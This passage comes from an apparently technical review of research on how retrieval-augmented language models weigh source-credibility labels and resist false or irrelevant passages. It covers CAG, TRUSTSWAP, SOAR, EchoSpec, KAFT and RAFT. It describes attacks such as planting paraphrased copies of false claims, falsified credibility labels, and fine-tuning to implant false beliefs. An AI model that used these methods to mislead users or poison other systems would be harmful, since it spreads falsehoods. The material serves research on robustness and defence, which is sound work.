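The average gain was 14.4 points for the smaller model and 10.3 for the larger. Most of it came from MuSiQue, where up to 90% of the passages are distractors. The passages stayed the same, so the trained models clearly respond to the labels. But the ideal labels also reveal where the answer is, which a rating of a source's honesty would not do. The experiment compares imperfect labels with ideal ones and does not include deliberately misleading labels, such as a high-credibility label on a false passage.

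The opposite error, a low label on a true passage, matters because it could lead the model to reject a correction, but none of the tests measures it separately. The retriever's labels must sometimes mark a useful passage as low, but the scores combine those cases with all the others. In the fake-news test, a low label means that a language model wrote the article as a fake. One published example asks which Republican candidate left the 2024 presidential race the previous weekend. The right answer is Mike Pence, and the wrong option is Nikki Haley. One of the "fake" articles accidentally reports something that was true at the time, that Haley was staying in the race. But it doesn't name Pence, so the example doesn't test whether the model would accept an answer from a low-labelled source.

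The correction-acceptance rate for such sources is therefore unknown. A model that ignored every low-labelled passage would do very well on the fake-news test, and a user would notice the problem only when an obscure website was right. Training seems to do little harm when most passages are good. With 20% irrelevant documents, the lowest level tested, the trained LLaMA-2-7B scored 0.963 on RGB, compared with 0.903 for the untrained model with labels.

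Pan and colleagues also suggest giving high labels to documents that match a user's interests, or to an organization's private data. These uses show that the label is an instruction about which passages to prefer, so it leads to true answers only if whoever assigns it has a good way to judge what is true.

### Where the labels could come from

Later researchers have tried to produce such a measure automatically. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates credibility from agreement among the retrieved passages. It turns each passage into a vector and gives higher scores to passages whose vectors are close to the others. It then adds low, medium or high labels to the prompt, without training the answering model. To reduce errors, it repeats this with several ways of computing the vectors and chooses the response most similar to the rest.

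With Mistral-7B, this raised accuracy by between 1.8 and 7.0 points on four question sets. Gemma-7B gained 21.5 points on the PopQA set but lost 4.0 on HotpotQA. The gains do not come from the labels alone, since the method combines them with a form of voting. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can give high scores to unreliable passages when they form a majority. Copies of a false report would also support one another, much as repetition misled the models that Schuster and colleagues tested.

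A developer can also train a separate model to produce the scores. *TRACE* (2025) describes a model with one billion parameters that reads an article and outputs a reliability score from 0.1 to 1.0. This model learns to predict the rating, whereas in CAG the rating is part of the input. No source appears in both the training and the test data, so the model can't succeed by memorizing publishers and has to judge from the text. However, an attacker can imitate the text of a reliable article.

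*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes two other recent projects. Epistemic Context Learning shows that models can base their trust in other models on a record of earlier interactions. Learn2Discern, a benchmark, attributes altered answers to real news sites that have external reliability scores. It distinguishes models that misjudge a site from those that judge it correctly but underuse that judgement. CAG can help only with the underuse.

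### Labels without training in newer models

CAG's base models are now old, and newer ones may need less training to use a label. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CrAM*, gave three models four retrieved Wikipedia passages and one false article that GPT-3.5 had written. They then added a credibility score of 10 to each Wikipedia passage and 1 to the false article. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions (NQ):

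| Model | TriviaQA, no scores | TriviaQA, scores | NQ, no scores | NQ, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 28.0 | 23.1 | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 25.0 | 27.4 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.8 | 53.5 | 16.0 | 29.9 |

Llama 3's accuracy on TriviaQA had been 64.3% with only the four Wikipedia passages, so the credibility scores restored about 60% of the accuracy it lost when the false article was added. Llama 2, the model family behind two of the three CAG models, barely improved with the scores on one dataset and got worse on the other. Deng and colleagues also tested the original CAG-13B, which did worse than their own method of adjusting attention, but they did not repeat the CAG training on a newer model.

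*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that models still vary widely in how they respond to a source's stated reliability. The prompts attributed a wrong answer to a source described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma followed the wrong answer in 1.3% of cases at the lowest level and 58.6% at the highest. A Claude model followed it in 2.6% of cases at the lowest level, 2.1% at the middle one and 20.3% at the highest. GPT-5.4's rate changed little, and Qwen3-32B followed sources with low and high stated reliability about equally often. Following a source described as 90% reliable can be reasonable, so these figures measure sensitivity to the description and not necessarily mistakes.

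On questions with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance and should not influence the model's answer. If a source is never right, the model should rule out its answer. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that Gemma and Qwen moved substantially towards the source's answer in both cases. They also moved further when the stated reliability was 1% than when it was 5%. These models do not treat the stated reliability as a probability, so a developer who replaced CAG's three levels with percentages could not rely on them to apply Bayes' rule.

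### Learning trust from a source's record

A model can also learn how reliable a source is without an explicit rating. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a source's past accuracy affects how much a model learns from that source's later statements. These statements were in the model's training text, not in passages supplied with a question.

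The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. The training data contained questions and answers about the aliases and, separately, definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as source names. Definitions from the reliable source always matched the answers about the alias, while those from the unreliable source never did. For example, an unreliable definition might identify an alias as Socrates when the answers described somebody else.

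In a second stage, the model learned new definitions from both sources, this time without questions. All the new definitions were true, and the training did not reward the model for treating the two sources differently. Yet Pythia-2.8B, an open model from 2023, answered questions about the new aliases better when the definitions had come from the reliable source. The difference was small but held across 20 runs with different random strings. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

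The same result shows a drawback. Every new definition was true, so the model was learning less from some true statements because of their source's record. Another version of the experiment varied how well a source's name predicted accuracy. When the name did not predict accuracy, the model treated both sources alike. When it was 95% predictive, the model absorbed false definitions from the reliable source more than true ones from the unreliable source. Such a record justifies a strong preference for the reliable source, but the training data also contained answers that contradicted the false definitions, and the model gave the source's name more weight than those answers.

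Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a partial explanation. The gradient of a training example is the direction in which the model's weights should change to predict that example better. For reliable definitions, this direction was closer to the one that improved answers about the same alias, so learning the definition also improved those answers. The effect weakened with larger training batches, as this explanation predicts, but overall performance also fell, so the evidence is inconclusive.

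The effect was first noticeable in models with about one billion parameters, grew with size, and also appeared in LLaMA-2-7B. But the data were artificial, and one result doesn't fit a simple account of trust. When the question asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better with definitions from a new source than with those from the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this. The expected order returned when they combined both stages of training.

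Simply stating that a text is unreliable may not have the same effect. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents to implant false beliefs. Adding a clear notice that the documents were false weakened the beliefs only when the claims were egregious. The models easily recognized the notice when asked about it, but still absorbed the claims. The earlier experiment differed because the model had seen many examples in which a source was right or wrong.

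Fine-tuning on enough labeled examples can also make a model accept falsehoods. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an attempt to make a model treat any statement inside a special "facts" tag like knowledge from its original training. The researchers fine-tuned the model on invented documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in the tag before each one. The more facts they used in training, the more often the model believed new false statements in the tag.

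## Reinforcement learning with source labels: fact-checking and search agents

The CAG models learned to use credibility labels by imitating explanations. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and a program rewards the right ones, regardless of how the model reached them. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) found in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* that such training can make a fact-checking model's verdicts depend more on its sources' labels, even when labels aren't part of the reward.

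### Swapping the labels

Their test, TRUSTSWAP, gives a model a claim and several pieces of evidence. Each piece has a text, the name of its source website, and a label of high, medium, low or unknown. The model replies with a verdict (the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or isn't enough to decide), a confidence between 0 and 1, and whether it needs more evidence. The researchers then swap the high and low labels, keep everything else the same, and run the model again. The model always chooses its most probable next token, so any difference between the two replies comes from the labels.

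Su and colleagues propose that source labels should affect a model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence, but that the text of the evidence alone should decide the verdict. In one example, the claim was that ICE, the American immigration agency, had removed thousands of gang members, and the evidence was two figures from ice.gov, 5,396 and 5,872. With high labels, a model supported the claim with a confidence of 0.95. With low labels, its confidence fell to between 0.3 and 0.5 and it asked for more evidence, as the proposed rule allows, but it also changed its verdict to "not enough information", which the rule does not allow.

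The test has 1,584 claims from three datasets: 984 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, 400 from CONFACT, whose sources often conflict, and 200 scientific claims from SciFact. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change after the swap, counting only cases where the model's confidence was at least 0.7 before or after the swap. A flip is either a reversal between "supports" and "refutes" or a change to or from "not enough information".

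The table gives results for AVeriTeC. The last two columns cover claims with high labels but no low ones, so the swap could only lower the labels. GRPO is the training method described below.

| Model | Flip rate | Reversals | Change in confidence (points) | Change in search requests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 7.6% | 1.2% | −6.6 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 8.9% | 1.9% | −7.3 | +6.7 |
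| Qwen3 8B | 10.5% | 4.2% | −11.0 | +11.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, GRPO | 15.0% | 2.6% | −12.4 | +17.3 |
| Veri-R1 3B | 20.3% | 2.6% | −14.3 | +17.6 |

Confidence moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons across models, datasets and prompts, and so did search requests. The models therefore interpreted the labels correctly, but the labels also affected their verdicts. Veri-R1, an existing fact-checker trained by reinforcement learning, had flip rates of 16% to 50% across the datasets and prompts. Su and colleagues did not test the model it was trained from, so the high rates may not come from its training.

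Stating the rule in the prompt made results worse in 14 of 15 comparisons. For the trained 4B model, the flip rate on AVeriTeC rose from 8.9% to 20.0%, and almost all of the increase came from verdicts changing to or from "not enough information". But the same prompt told models not to commit to a verdict when they had only low-trust evidence, so the models were partly following instructions.

### When a label should change the verdict

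These flips are mistakes if the model is judging whether a text supports a claim, because that does not depend on who published the text. But if the question is whether the claim is true, a flip can be reasonable, since a statement from an unreliable source is weaker evidence. The standard TRUSTSWAP prompt tells the model to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, while people who consult a fact-checker usually want to know whether the claim is true.

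Suppose that sources with high labels are right 95% of the time, sources with low labels are right 60% of the time, and a claim has a 50% chance of being true before the model sees any evidence. One supporting source with a high label raises the claim's probability to 0.95, while one with a low label raises it only to 0.60. A system that gives no verdict below 0.70 should therefore change from "supports" to "not enough information" when the source's label changes from high to low. Many of the flips look like this. For the trained 4B model, 78% of flips were to or from "not enough information". Most of these were to "not enough information", and they nearly always happened when labels fell.

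When sources conflict, TRUSTSWAP can count a correct change of verdict as an error. If a source with a high label supports the claim and one with a low label refutes it, Bayes' rule gives odds of 19 ÷ 1.5, or about 12.7 to 1, that the claim is true. Swapping the labels makes the odds about 12.7 to 1 against it, so a model that judged the claim correctly would reverse its verdict. In CONFACT, 167 of the 400 claims have sources with both high and low labels.

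In 74% of the trained 4B model's reversals, all the high labels fall together, and Su and colleagues argue that differences in reliability cannot explain these cases. That is true if all the sources agree, but the evidence can also include sources with medium or unknown labels, which stay the same. If one of these sources contradicts a source whose label has fallen, it may now deserve more weight. Similarly, a source that supports a claim may outweigh parametric knowledge that counts against it when the source's label is high, but not when it is low. Some reversals may therefore be correct inferences about whether the claim is true.

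A model uses a label as a shortcut when it applies the label without regard to what the source says. If a source that refutes a claim gets a lower label, the model should judge the claim more likely to be true. A model that has only learned to associate low labels with false claims would move towards "refutes" instead. To tell the two apart, we need to know the direction of each flip and whether the source supports or refutes the claim, and the published flip rates don't show this.

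The flip rate also doesn't measure whether the labels made a verdict better or worse. One flip corrected a mistake. The trained 4B model supported the false claim that people had not practised social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis, then refuted it with equal confidence once a Facebook source's label rose from low to high. Overall, though, the swap lowered the model's accuracy on claims whose correct verdict was "supports" from 49.2% to 45.2%, and hardly changed its accuracy on claims whose correct verdict was "refutes".

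The best rule also depends on what an attacker can change. Su and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter labels but not texts, and a model that ignored labels in its verdicts would resist such an attack. But if an attacker plants false documents, an accurate low-credibility label may be the only clue that the text is false. The researchers argue that ignoring labels in the verdict loses no information, since the model can report lower confidence instead. This helps only if the user takes the confidence into account, and it doesn't settle which side the model should choose when sources disagree.

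A system can also leave a conflict between sources unresolved. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a fact-checker whose software requires a verdict of "conflicting evidence" whenever some passages support a claim and others contradict it. Source labels then can't settle the dispute, so one bad website could prevent a clear verdict on a well-supported claim. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle contradictory documents, has a similar weakness because it treats a conflict between two good sources the same as one caused by a conspiracy website.

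### Why rewarding verdicts can increase the effect of labels

Su and colleagues trained the Qwen3 models, which date from 2025, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answers the same question several times, and each answer receives a reward. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

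Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose five of eight verdicts are right, and a right verdict gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each right answer has an advantage of about 0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a right verdict based on a label gets as much credit as one based on the evidence.

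The labels also helped predict verdicts in the training data. Of the 311 training claims, every one with a low-labelled source had "refutes" as the correct verdict, so a model could get all of those claims right without reading the evidence. The reward also included points for following the format and citing evidence, but none of its terms used the labels.

After 25 training steps, the 8B model's flip rate had risen by 2 to 7 percentage points in all six combinations of dataset and prompt. On AVeriTeC with the standard prompt, it rose from 10.5% to an average of 15.0% across five training runs, while accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the 8B model's greater dependence on labels. For the 4B model, the changes were small and went in both directions.

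The link between low labels and "refutes" may be only part of the explanation. In the 8B model, flips to or from "not enough information" rose from 6.3% to 12.5% of cases, while reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. If the model had just learned to answer "refutes" whenever it saw a low label, reversals would probably have risen. Training also increased how often the model chose "not enough information", from 16% to 26% of cases, which may have left more of its verdicts close to the point where a label could change them. Training on data in which labels and verdicts are unrelated would help separate these explanations, but Su and colleagues leave that experiment for future work.

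### Training on swapped labels

Their remedy, trust-swap augmentation, includes each training claim twice, once with its original labels and once with high and low exchanged, and keeps the same correct verdict. Low labels then appear with all three verdicts, so they no longer indicate "refutes". However, evidence with both high and low labels still has both after the swap, and the correct verdict for every training claim with such evidence is still "refutes".

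The model answers each version eight times, and GRPO compares rewards only among answers to the same version. Suppose the correct verdict on a claim is "supports", but only two of the eight answers give it when the labels are low. Those two get an advantage of about 1.73, and the other six get −0.58. The model learns to give the correct verdict despite the low labels. The reward does not penalize it for changing its confidence or asking for more evidence.

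Su and colleagues compared this method with changes to the reward. A trust-aware reward gave points when confidence and search requests matched the labels, and when the verdict agreed with a separate model that compared the claim with the evidence. One variant also rewarded abstaining on weakly supported claims. A consistency reward gave points for correct verdicts on both versions and deducted points when the verdicts differed. The table shows the 4B results on AVeriTeC with the standard prompt. The confidence and search responses are average changes in the intended direction, in percentage points, and should not shrink.

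| Training | Flip rate | Confidence response | Search response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 8.9% | 7.0 | 6.6 | 61.7% |
| Trust-aware reward | 9.7% | 7.3 | 7.1 | 62.5% |
| Trust-aware reward, with abstention | 8.8% | 7.2 | 6.4 | 63.4% |
| Consistency reward | 9.7% | 8.0 | 6.4 | 61.8% |
| Swapped labels | 7.8% | 6.4 | 6.3 | 62.3% |
| Swapped labels and consistency reward | 7.3% | 6.3 | 5.6 | 61.2% |

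Swapped-label training reduced the flip rate without lowering accuracy or significantly weakening the legitimate uses of labels. Adding the consistency reward reduced flips further here but weakened the search response. Training with the consistency reward alone also used both versions of each claim, but it did not help. It put all 16 answers in one group, and using separate groups with the same reward gave a flip rate 2.4 points lower. How GRPO groups the answers therefore seems to matter as much as the examples.

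Swapped-label training lowered the flip rate by only 1.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.0), or about six fewer changed verdicts per run on 984 claims. It also reduced flips on AVeriTeC with the other prompt and on CONFACT with both prompts, but made no clear difference on SciFact. It still reduced flips when the researchers replaced every label with "unknown". When they instead lowered each label by one level, the reduction was not statistically significant.

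All of the improvement on AVeriTeC with the standard prompt came from fewer changes to or from "not enough information", which are the easiest changes to justify. Reversals stayed at 1.9%. At 8B, the flip rate fell only from 15.0% to 14.7%, well within the variation between runs, and reversals rose slightly. The 8B training used a learning rate four times smaller because training was unstable at the original rate, and this might have weakened the method. Whether longer training or a larger dataset would help is unknown.

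### SOAR: memory or search results

The TRUSTSWAP models could ask for more evidence, but nobody ran the extra searches. A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train such agents to declare whether their answers came from their own parametric knowledge or from the retrieved passages. The method does not rate publishers or use credibility labels.

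For each query, a search engine returns three passages. The model separately lists relevant facts from memory, seeing only the query. The agent then receives both lists and, before answering, declares whether its answer is "internal" or "external". The reward is:

reward = 1 for a right answer + 0.2 for the correct format + 0.1 if the answer matches the declared source

A right answer that matches its declared source receives a reward of 1.3. A wrong answer copied from a false passage and declared "external" receives 0.3, while a wrong answer that matches neither list receives 0.2. The reward strongly favours right answers, but among wrong ones it slightly favours repeating a false passage. The agent can learn when memory or search results are usually more reliable, but the method does not teach it to prefer one website to another.

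With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the method raised average accuracy on seven question sets to 41.4%, against 38.6% for the best competing method. With 7 billion parameters, it reached 44.8%, against 42.5%. Huang and colleagues also measured how often an agent's reasoning was not based on the information it had been given. For the 3B model, this rate was 16.1% with Search-R1, an earlier method that rewards right answers, and 4.1% with SOAR. SOAR's rate was 6.8% without the reward for matching the declared source, so most of the reduction came from listing the two kinds of information separately. Some of the reduction may be due to how the rate was measured. SOAR puts the model's recollections in the same information block as the passages, so a judge that saw the whole block could count an answer from memory as grounded.

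In another experiment, the researchers put misleading passages into 5% of the training examples, choosing questions that the model could answer from memory. SOAR's average accuracy fell by 1.9 points and Search-R1's by 3.9. The experiment tests how well the training withstands some bad data, but it doesn't show how often the agent adopts a false passage in use. Huang and colleagues leave the study of deliberate misinformation to future work.

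### Search agents and repeated claims

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested search agents on deliberate falsehoods, again without labels. They added up to eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection of Wikipedia passages and left the passage with the right answer in place. Eight copies overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that the agents had previously got right. The copies filled the top search results, and the agents usually stopped searching before they found the original passage. They followed the false claim in 25% to 34% of cases when they found that passage, and in 70% to 85% when they did not. Searching again could therefore help these agents more than better judgement of the passages they already had.

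The researchers first fine-tuned a model on examples of searches that got past the copies, then trained it with a version of GRPO. A right answer earned a reward of 1 if the agent had found the original passage and 0.25 otherwise. Abstaining when an answer was available earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 0.1. Once the agent has found the original passage, answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the answer's probability of being right is above 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%.

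Ordinary GRPO can distort this calculation because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If some answers in a group are abstentions and the rest are wrong, their advantages are the same whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10. The researchers removed the division so that the size of the penalty would affect the advantages.

The table compares three agents based on Qwen2.5 7B. One language model wrote the training claims, and another wrote the claims in this test. Accuracy with a changed passage is the share of questions for which the agent gave the new answer after the researchers edited the original passage.

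| Agent | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, changed passage | Accuracy, eight true copies | False-adoption rate, eight false copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.8% | 10.2% | 42.5% | 60.5% |
| Search-R1 | 28.5% | 19.3% | 50.7% | 67.6% |
| EchoSpec | 28.6% | 16.9% | 43.3% | 38.8% |

Compared with Search-R1, EchoSpec training greatly reduced false adoption without lowering clean accuracy. However, the agent made less use of repeated true claims and gave the new answer less often when the original passage had changed. Yang and colleagues attribute some of the missed changes to the agent abstaining when the edited passage contradicted its parametric knowledge. With eight false copies, even the trained agent found the original passage in only 24% of cases and answered correctly in 15%.

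## Training on irrelevant and counterfactual passages: KAFT and its successors

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from its rewards when a passage helps. Supervised fine-tuning is more direct, because the developer supplies the correct response for each passage. If a passage is false, the developer must decide whether to train the model to repeat it or to give the true answer anyway. Li and colleagues chose repetition when they designed knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT) in 2022, but several later methods train the model to give the true answer.

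### The order of priority

KAFT ranks the information available to a model:

relevant passage > parametric knowledge > irrelevant passage

A relevant passage, in their sense, can still be false. Let M be the model before fine-tuning, M′ the model afterwards, *q* the question and *c* the passage. The training then aims for:

M′(c + q) = the answer in the passage, if *c* is relevant

M′(c + q) = M(q), if *c* is irrelevant

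The second line means that an irrelevant passage should change nothing. The model should give the answer it would have given without a passage, even if that answer was wrong. Nobody tells the model which passages are relevant, so it has to work this out from the text. Each target also includes a short tag:

| Passage | Answer the model learns to give | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and true | The right answer | from context |
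| Counterfactual | The false answer in the passage | from context |
| Irrelevant | The original model's own answer | irrelevant context |
| None | The original model's own answer | empty context |

The tags show a user where an answer came from but not whether it is right, because true and counterfactual passages get the same tag.

Li and colleagues filled in the last two rows by asking each original model the questions without a passage. For most models, the prompt included a few examples answered with "I don't know" or a question mark, so that the model could decline to answer. Each model needed its own training set because models differ in what they know. Li and colleagues suggest generating these answers during training instead, but the model would then have to process each such example twice.

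The training questions came from four public datasets. The sampling weights in the paper's appendix imply that only about 5% of the training examples were counterfactual.

### How to make a counterfactual passage

According to one of the original passages, the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, disbanded on 25 February 1991 at a meeting of ministers in Hungary. The question is in which country officials met to dissolve it. Li and colleagues prompted the language model T5 XXL to play a game of writing fake answers, with examples such as "Somalia" for the country the United States fought in the First World War. For the Warsaw Pact question, T5 generated "Russia".

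The researchers discarded fake answers that were too long or too similar to the real one. They then replaced every "Hungary" in the passage with "Russia" and made "Russia" the target answer. The example includes no publisher or other source information that would help a model tell the altered passage from a true one. Detecting the error would not help the model in training either, because the rewarded answer is "Russia".

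Such training could teach models false beliefs. To check, Li and colleagues asked the trained models the same questions without passages and counted how often they gave the counterfactual answers. The rate increased most for T5 XL, from 6.1% before training to 7.2% afterwards. For Google's PaLM models, it rose from 3.3% to 4.1% at 8 billion parameters and from 0.6% to 0.7% at 540 billion, but fell from 1.4% to 1.3% at 62 billion. The models had therefore memorized very few of the false answers, probably because they could predict each one from the passage that came with it.

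### What controllability measures

Li and colleagues call a model controllable if it follows a relevant passage that contradicts its parametric knowledge. To test this, they took trivia questions that all five original models had answered correctly without a passage and added a counterfactual passage to each. A model succeeded if its output contained more than 80% of the words in the passage's false answer.

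KAFT was compared with noisy fine-tuning, in which the target is always the true answer, even if the passage doesn't contain it. KAFT made PaLM 540B 24 times as controllable as noisy fine-tuning did, with similar accuracy on ordinary passages.

Every passage in this test was false, and the original models had answered the questions correctly on their own, so the controllability score measures how often a model adopted a false answer. KAFT increased this rate 24-fold over the noisily fine-tuned model. Since no rate can exceed 100%, that model must have adopted the false answer at most about 4% of the time, which would count as excellent resistance in research on misinformation.

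Li and colleagues wanted the model to follow altered passages because, like Longpre and colleagues, they treated those passages as stand-ins for updated facts. A developer could then correct a model without retraining it, by keeping a list of updated facts and putting the relevant ones in the prompt. KAFT makes such updates more effective, but it also makes the model more likely to accept falsehoods in the prompt, because the training doesn't teach it to judge whether a source is credible.

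The robustness test used questions paired with passages that were on topic but, according to human annotators, did not contain the answer. A model succeeded if fewer than half the words in its answer appeared in the passage. PaLM 540B with KAFT succeeded 1.6 times as often as the original model and 6 times as often as the model with noisy fine-tuning, which therefore succeeded in at most about 17% of cases.

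So the same model rejected nearly all false passages about familiar facts, but when a passage didn't answer the question, it usually took an answer from it anyway. It may have known few of the answers to the second set of questions, which Li and colleagues had not restricted to familiar facts. The robustness score also doesn't measure whether the model's own answer was right. A KAFT model answered the question about British art in Normandy with "In museums", which counts as a success whether or not it is true.

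### Less noise without counterfactual passages

Li and colleagues also found that models learn to ignore passages when the training data are noisy, meaning that some target answers don't follow from their passages. If a passage about Norman art is paired with a correct answer about British art, the model can't find the answer by reading, so many such examples train it to rely on memory instead.

The table shows how often two models followed counterfactual passages after training with less and less noise. None of the four training sets contained counterfactual passages.

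| Training data | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning | 15% | 37% |
| KAFT, passages count as relevant if they contain the answer's words | 20% | 51% |
| KAFT, stricter test of relevance | 33% | 54% |
| KAFT, without the TriviaQA examples | 52% | 69% |

The second row still contains noise because a passage can mention the right name without answering the question. The stricter test also checked how many words the passage shared with the question and used a separate model to judge whether the answer followed from the passage. The last step removed a whole dataset, so reduced noise may not explain all of the final increase. But the models in the last row followed passages most often in this TriviaQA test, even though they had not trained on any TriviaQA questions.

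The table shows that cleaning up training data can make a model more vulnerable to false evidence. PaLM 62B became more than three times as likely to repeat a falsehood, although it saw no deliberately falsified passages in training. It had learned only that relevant passages are right, which was true of its training data.

### One question, two targets

The Warsaw Pact question shows how KAFT differs from training on the true answer. Suppose that one model correctly answers "Hungary" without a passage and another wrongly answers "Poland". The table gives the target answer for each combination of model and passage:

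| Model's own answer | Passage | KAFT target | True-answer target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Hungary (true correction) | Hungary | Hungary |
| Hungary | Russia (false) | Russia | Hungary |
| Poland | Russia (false) | Russia | Hungary |
| Hungary | Names no country | Hungary | Hungary |
| Poland | Names no country | Poland | Hungary |

A model trained with KAFT can satisfy all of the first three rows by copying the country in the passage. If it does this 90% of the time, it accepts 90% of true corrections and 90% of falsehoods. KAFT teaches a model to tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones, but the gap between the model's correction-acceptance rate and its false-adoption rate stays at zero.

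The true-answer target rewards the model for accepting the correction and rejecting the falsehood. Both look much the same to the model because both contradict its memory, so the effect of the training depends on which cue it uses to distinguish them. It might rely on its memory whenever it is confident, but then it would also reject corrections to confident mistakes. It might use traces of editing, which works only if real falsehoods have similar traces. If there are several passages, it might follow the majority, but an attacker can plant more copies of a false passage.

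In the third and fifth rows, neither the passage nor the model's memory contains the true answer, so the model can only memorize the answer or guess. Li and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of noise.

For future work, they propose ranking passages by trust:

relevant passage 1 > relevant passage 2 > parametric knowledge > relevant passage 3 > irrelevant passages

The first might come from an encyclopedia, the second from a newspaper and the third from an anonymous post. A model trained on this order would ignore the post if it said "Russia". But a model that believed the answer was Poland would also ignore the post if it said "Hungary". The fixed order doesn't account for how confident the model is, although a weak source should be able to correct a guess. Somebody also has to rank the sources, as Credibility-aware Generation does with its labels.

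### Training with distractors

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to give the true answer whichever passage came with the question. The passage was the top search result, a low-ranked result or one retrieved for another question, each a third of the time. For questions that take several steps, the model also learned to write the intermediate questions and answers, with a new search at each step.

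Their training sets had only 1,000 to 1,600 examples, and training took at most three and a half hours on one graphics card. KAFT trained PaLM 540B for 15,000 steps of 32 examples each, or 480,000 in total.

The table compares this mixture with training on the top result alone and training without passages. It reports exact-match accuracy on Natural Questions (NQ) and F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. F1 gives credit for partly correct answers.

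| Training | NQ, top result | NQ, random passage | 2Wiki, top result | 2Wiki, random passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 42.8 | 31.1 | 64.6 | 40.4 |
| Top result only | 46.3 | 31.4 | 66.7 | 37.5 |
| Mixture | 45.7 | 33.8 | 66.9 | 41.6 |

The model trained and tested without passages scored 34.1 on NQ and 42.2 on 2Wiki. Random passages therefore did almost no harm to the model trained on the mixture, which used good search results about as well as a model trained only on those. Training helped more than size alone. With the top search result, Llama 2 70B without this training scored at most 42.4 on NQ, while the trained 13B model scored 45.7.

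Yoran and colleagues also examined NQ questions that an untrained model had answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with one. The wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of cases when the passage was a low-ranked result, and in 37% when it was random. A bad passage can thus cause mistakes that don't come from copying, which the false-adoption rate would not count.

This training looks like the noisy fine-tuning that Li and colleagues blamed for making models ignore passages, yet the model still made good use of them. One reason may be that Yoran and colleagues removed NQ questions that GPT-3 could not answer without help. Llama 2 was more likely to know the remaining answers, so fewer examples required it to guess. Unlike Li and colleagues, Yoran and colleagues also did not test the model on counterfactual passages, so it might have used passages to fill gaps in its knowledge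 but still have rejected those that contradicted it.

In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) adapted models to a fixed collection of documents, such as a company's files or programming manuals. Each training example has a question and several distractors, which are passages that don't help answer it. Most also include a "golden" passage that contains the answer. The model is trained to produce an explanation, written by GPT-4, that quotes the golden passage and ends with the right answer. For a question about where the hotel company linked to the Oberoi family has its head office, the explanation quotes one passage that connects the family to the Oberoi Group and another that places the group's head office in Delhi. It doesn't use a third passage, about a hotel in Jakarta.

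The table shows the percent accuracy of versions of Llama 2 7B on biomedical questions (PubMed), questions whose answers draw on several Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA), and three sets of programming tasks.

| Training, and input during the test | PubMed | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers, no passages | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
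| Plain answers, with passages | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 60.3 |
| RAFT without explanations | 68.3 | 25.6 | 59.1 | 86.6 | 83.2 |
| RAFT | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |

Without RAFT, adding passages lowered accuracy on four of the five tests. With RAFT, accuracy on Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub was about the same as for the model that used no passages, so the main benefit there was that passages did not lower accuracy. The explanations contributed much of the gain on HotpotQA and Hugging Face. The RAFT model still did worse on HotpotQA than GPT-3.5 with passages but no RAFT training (41.5).

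Zhang and colleagues removed the golden passage from some training examples but kept the target, to make the model memorize answers from the collection. As they describe the method, the target would then quote a passage missing from the input. This training may help if the collection never changes, but if a document changes, the model might quote the old version from memory and overlook the correction.

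Neither study added passages that stated a false answer. Relevant passages therefore nearly always supported the target answer, and a model could do well by following all of them, as in KAFT. RAFT's quotations would let a reader check that a passage contains the claim, but a model can quote a false passage as accurately as a true one.

### Adding false passages but keeping the true answer

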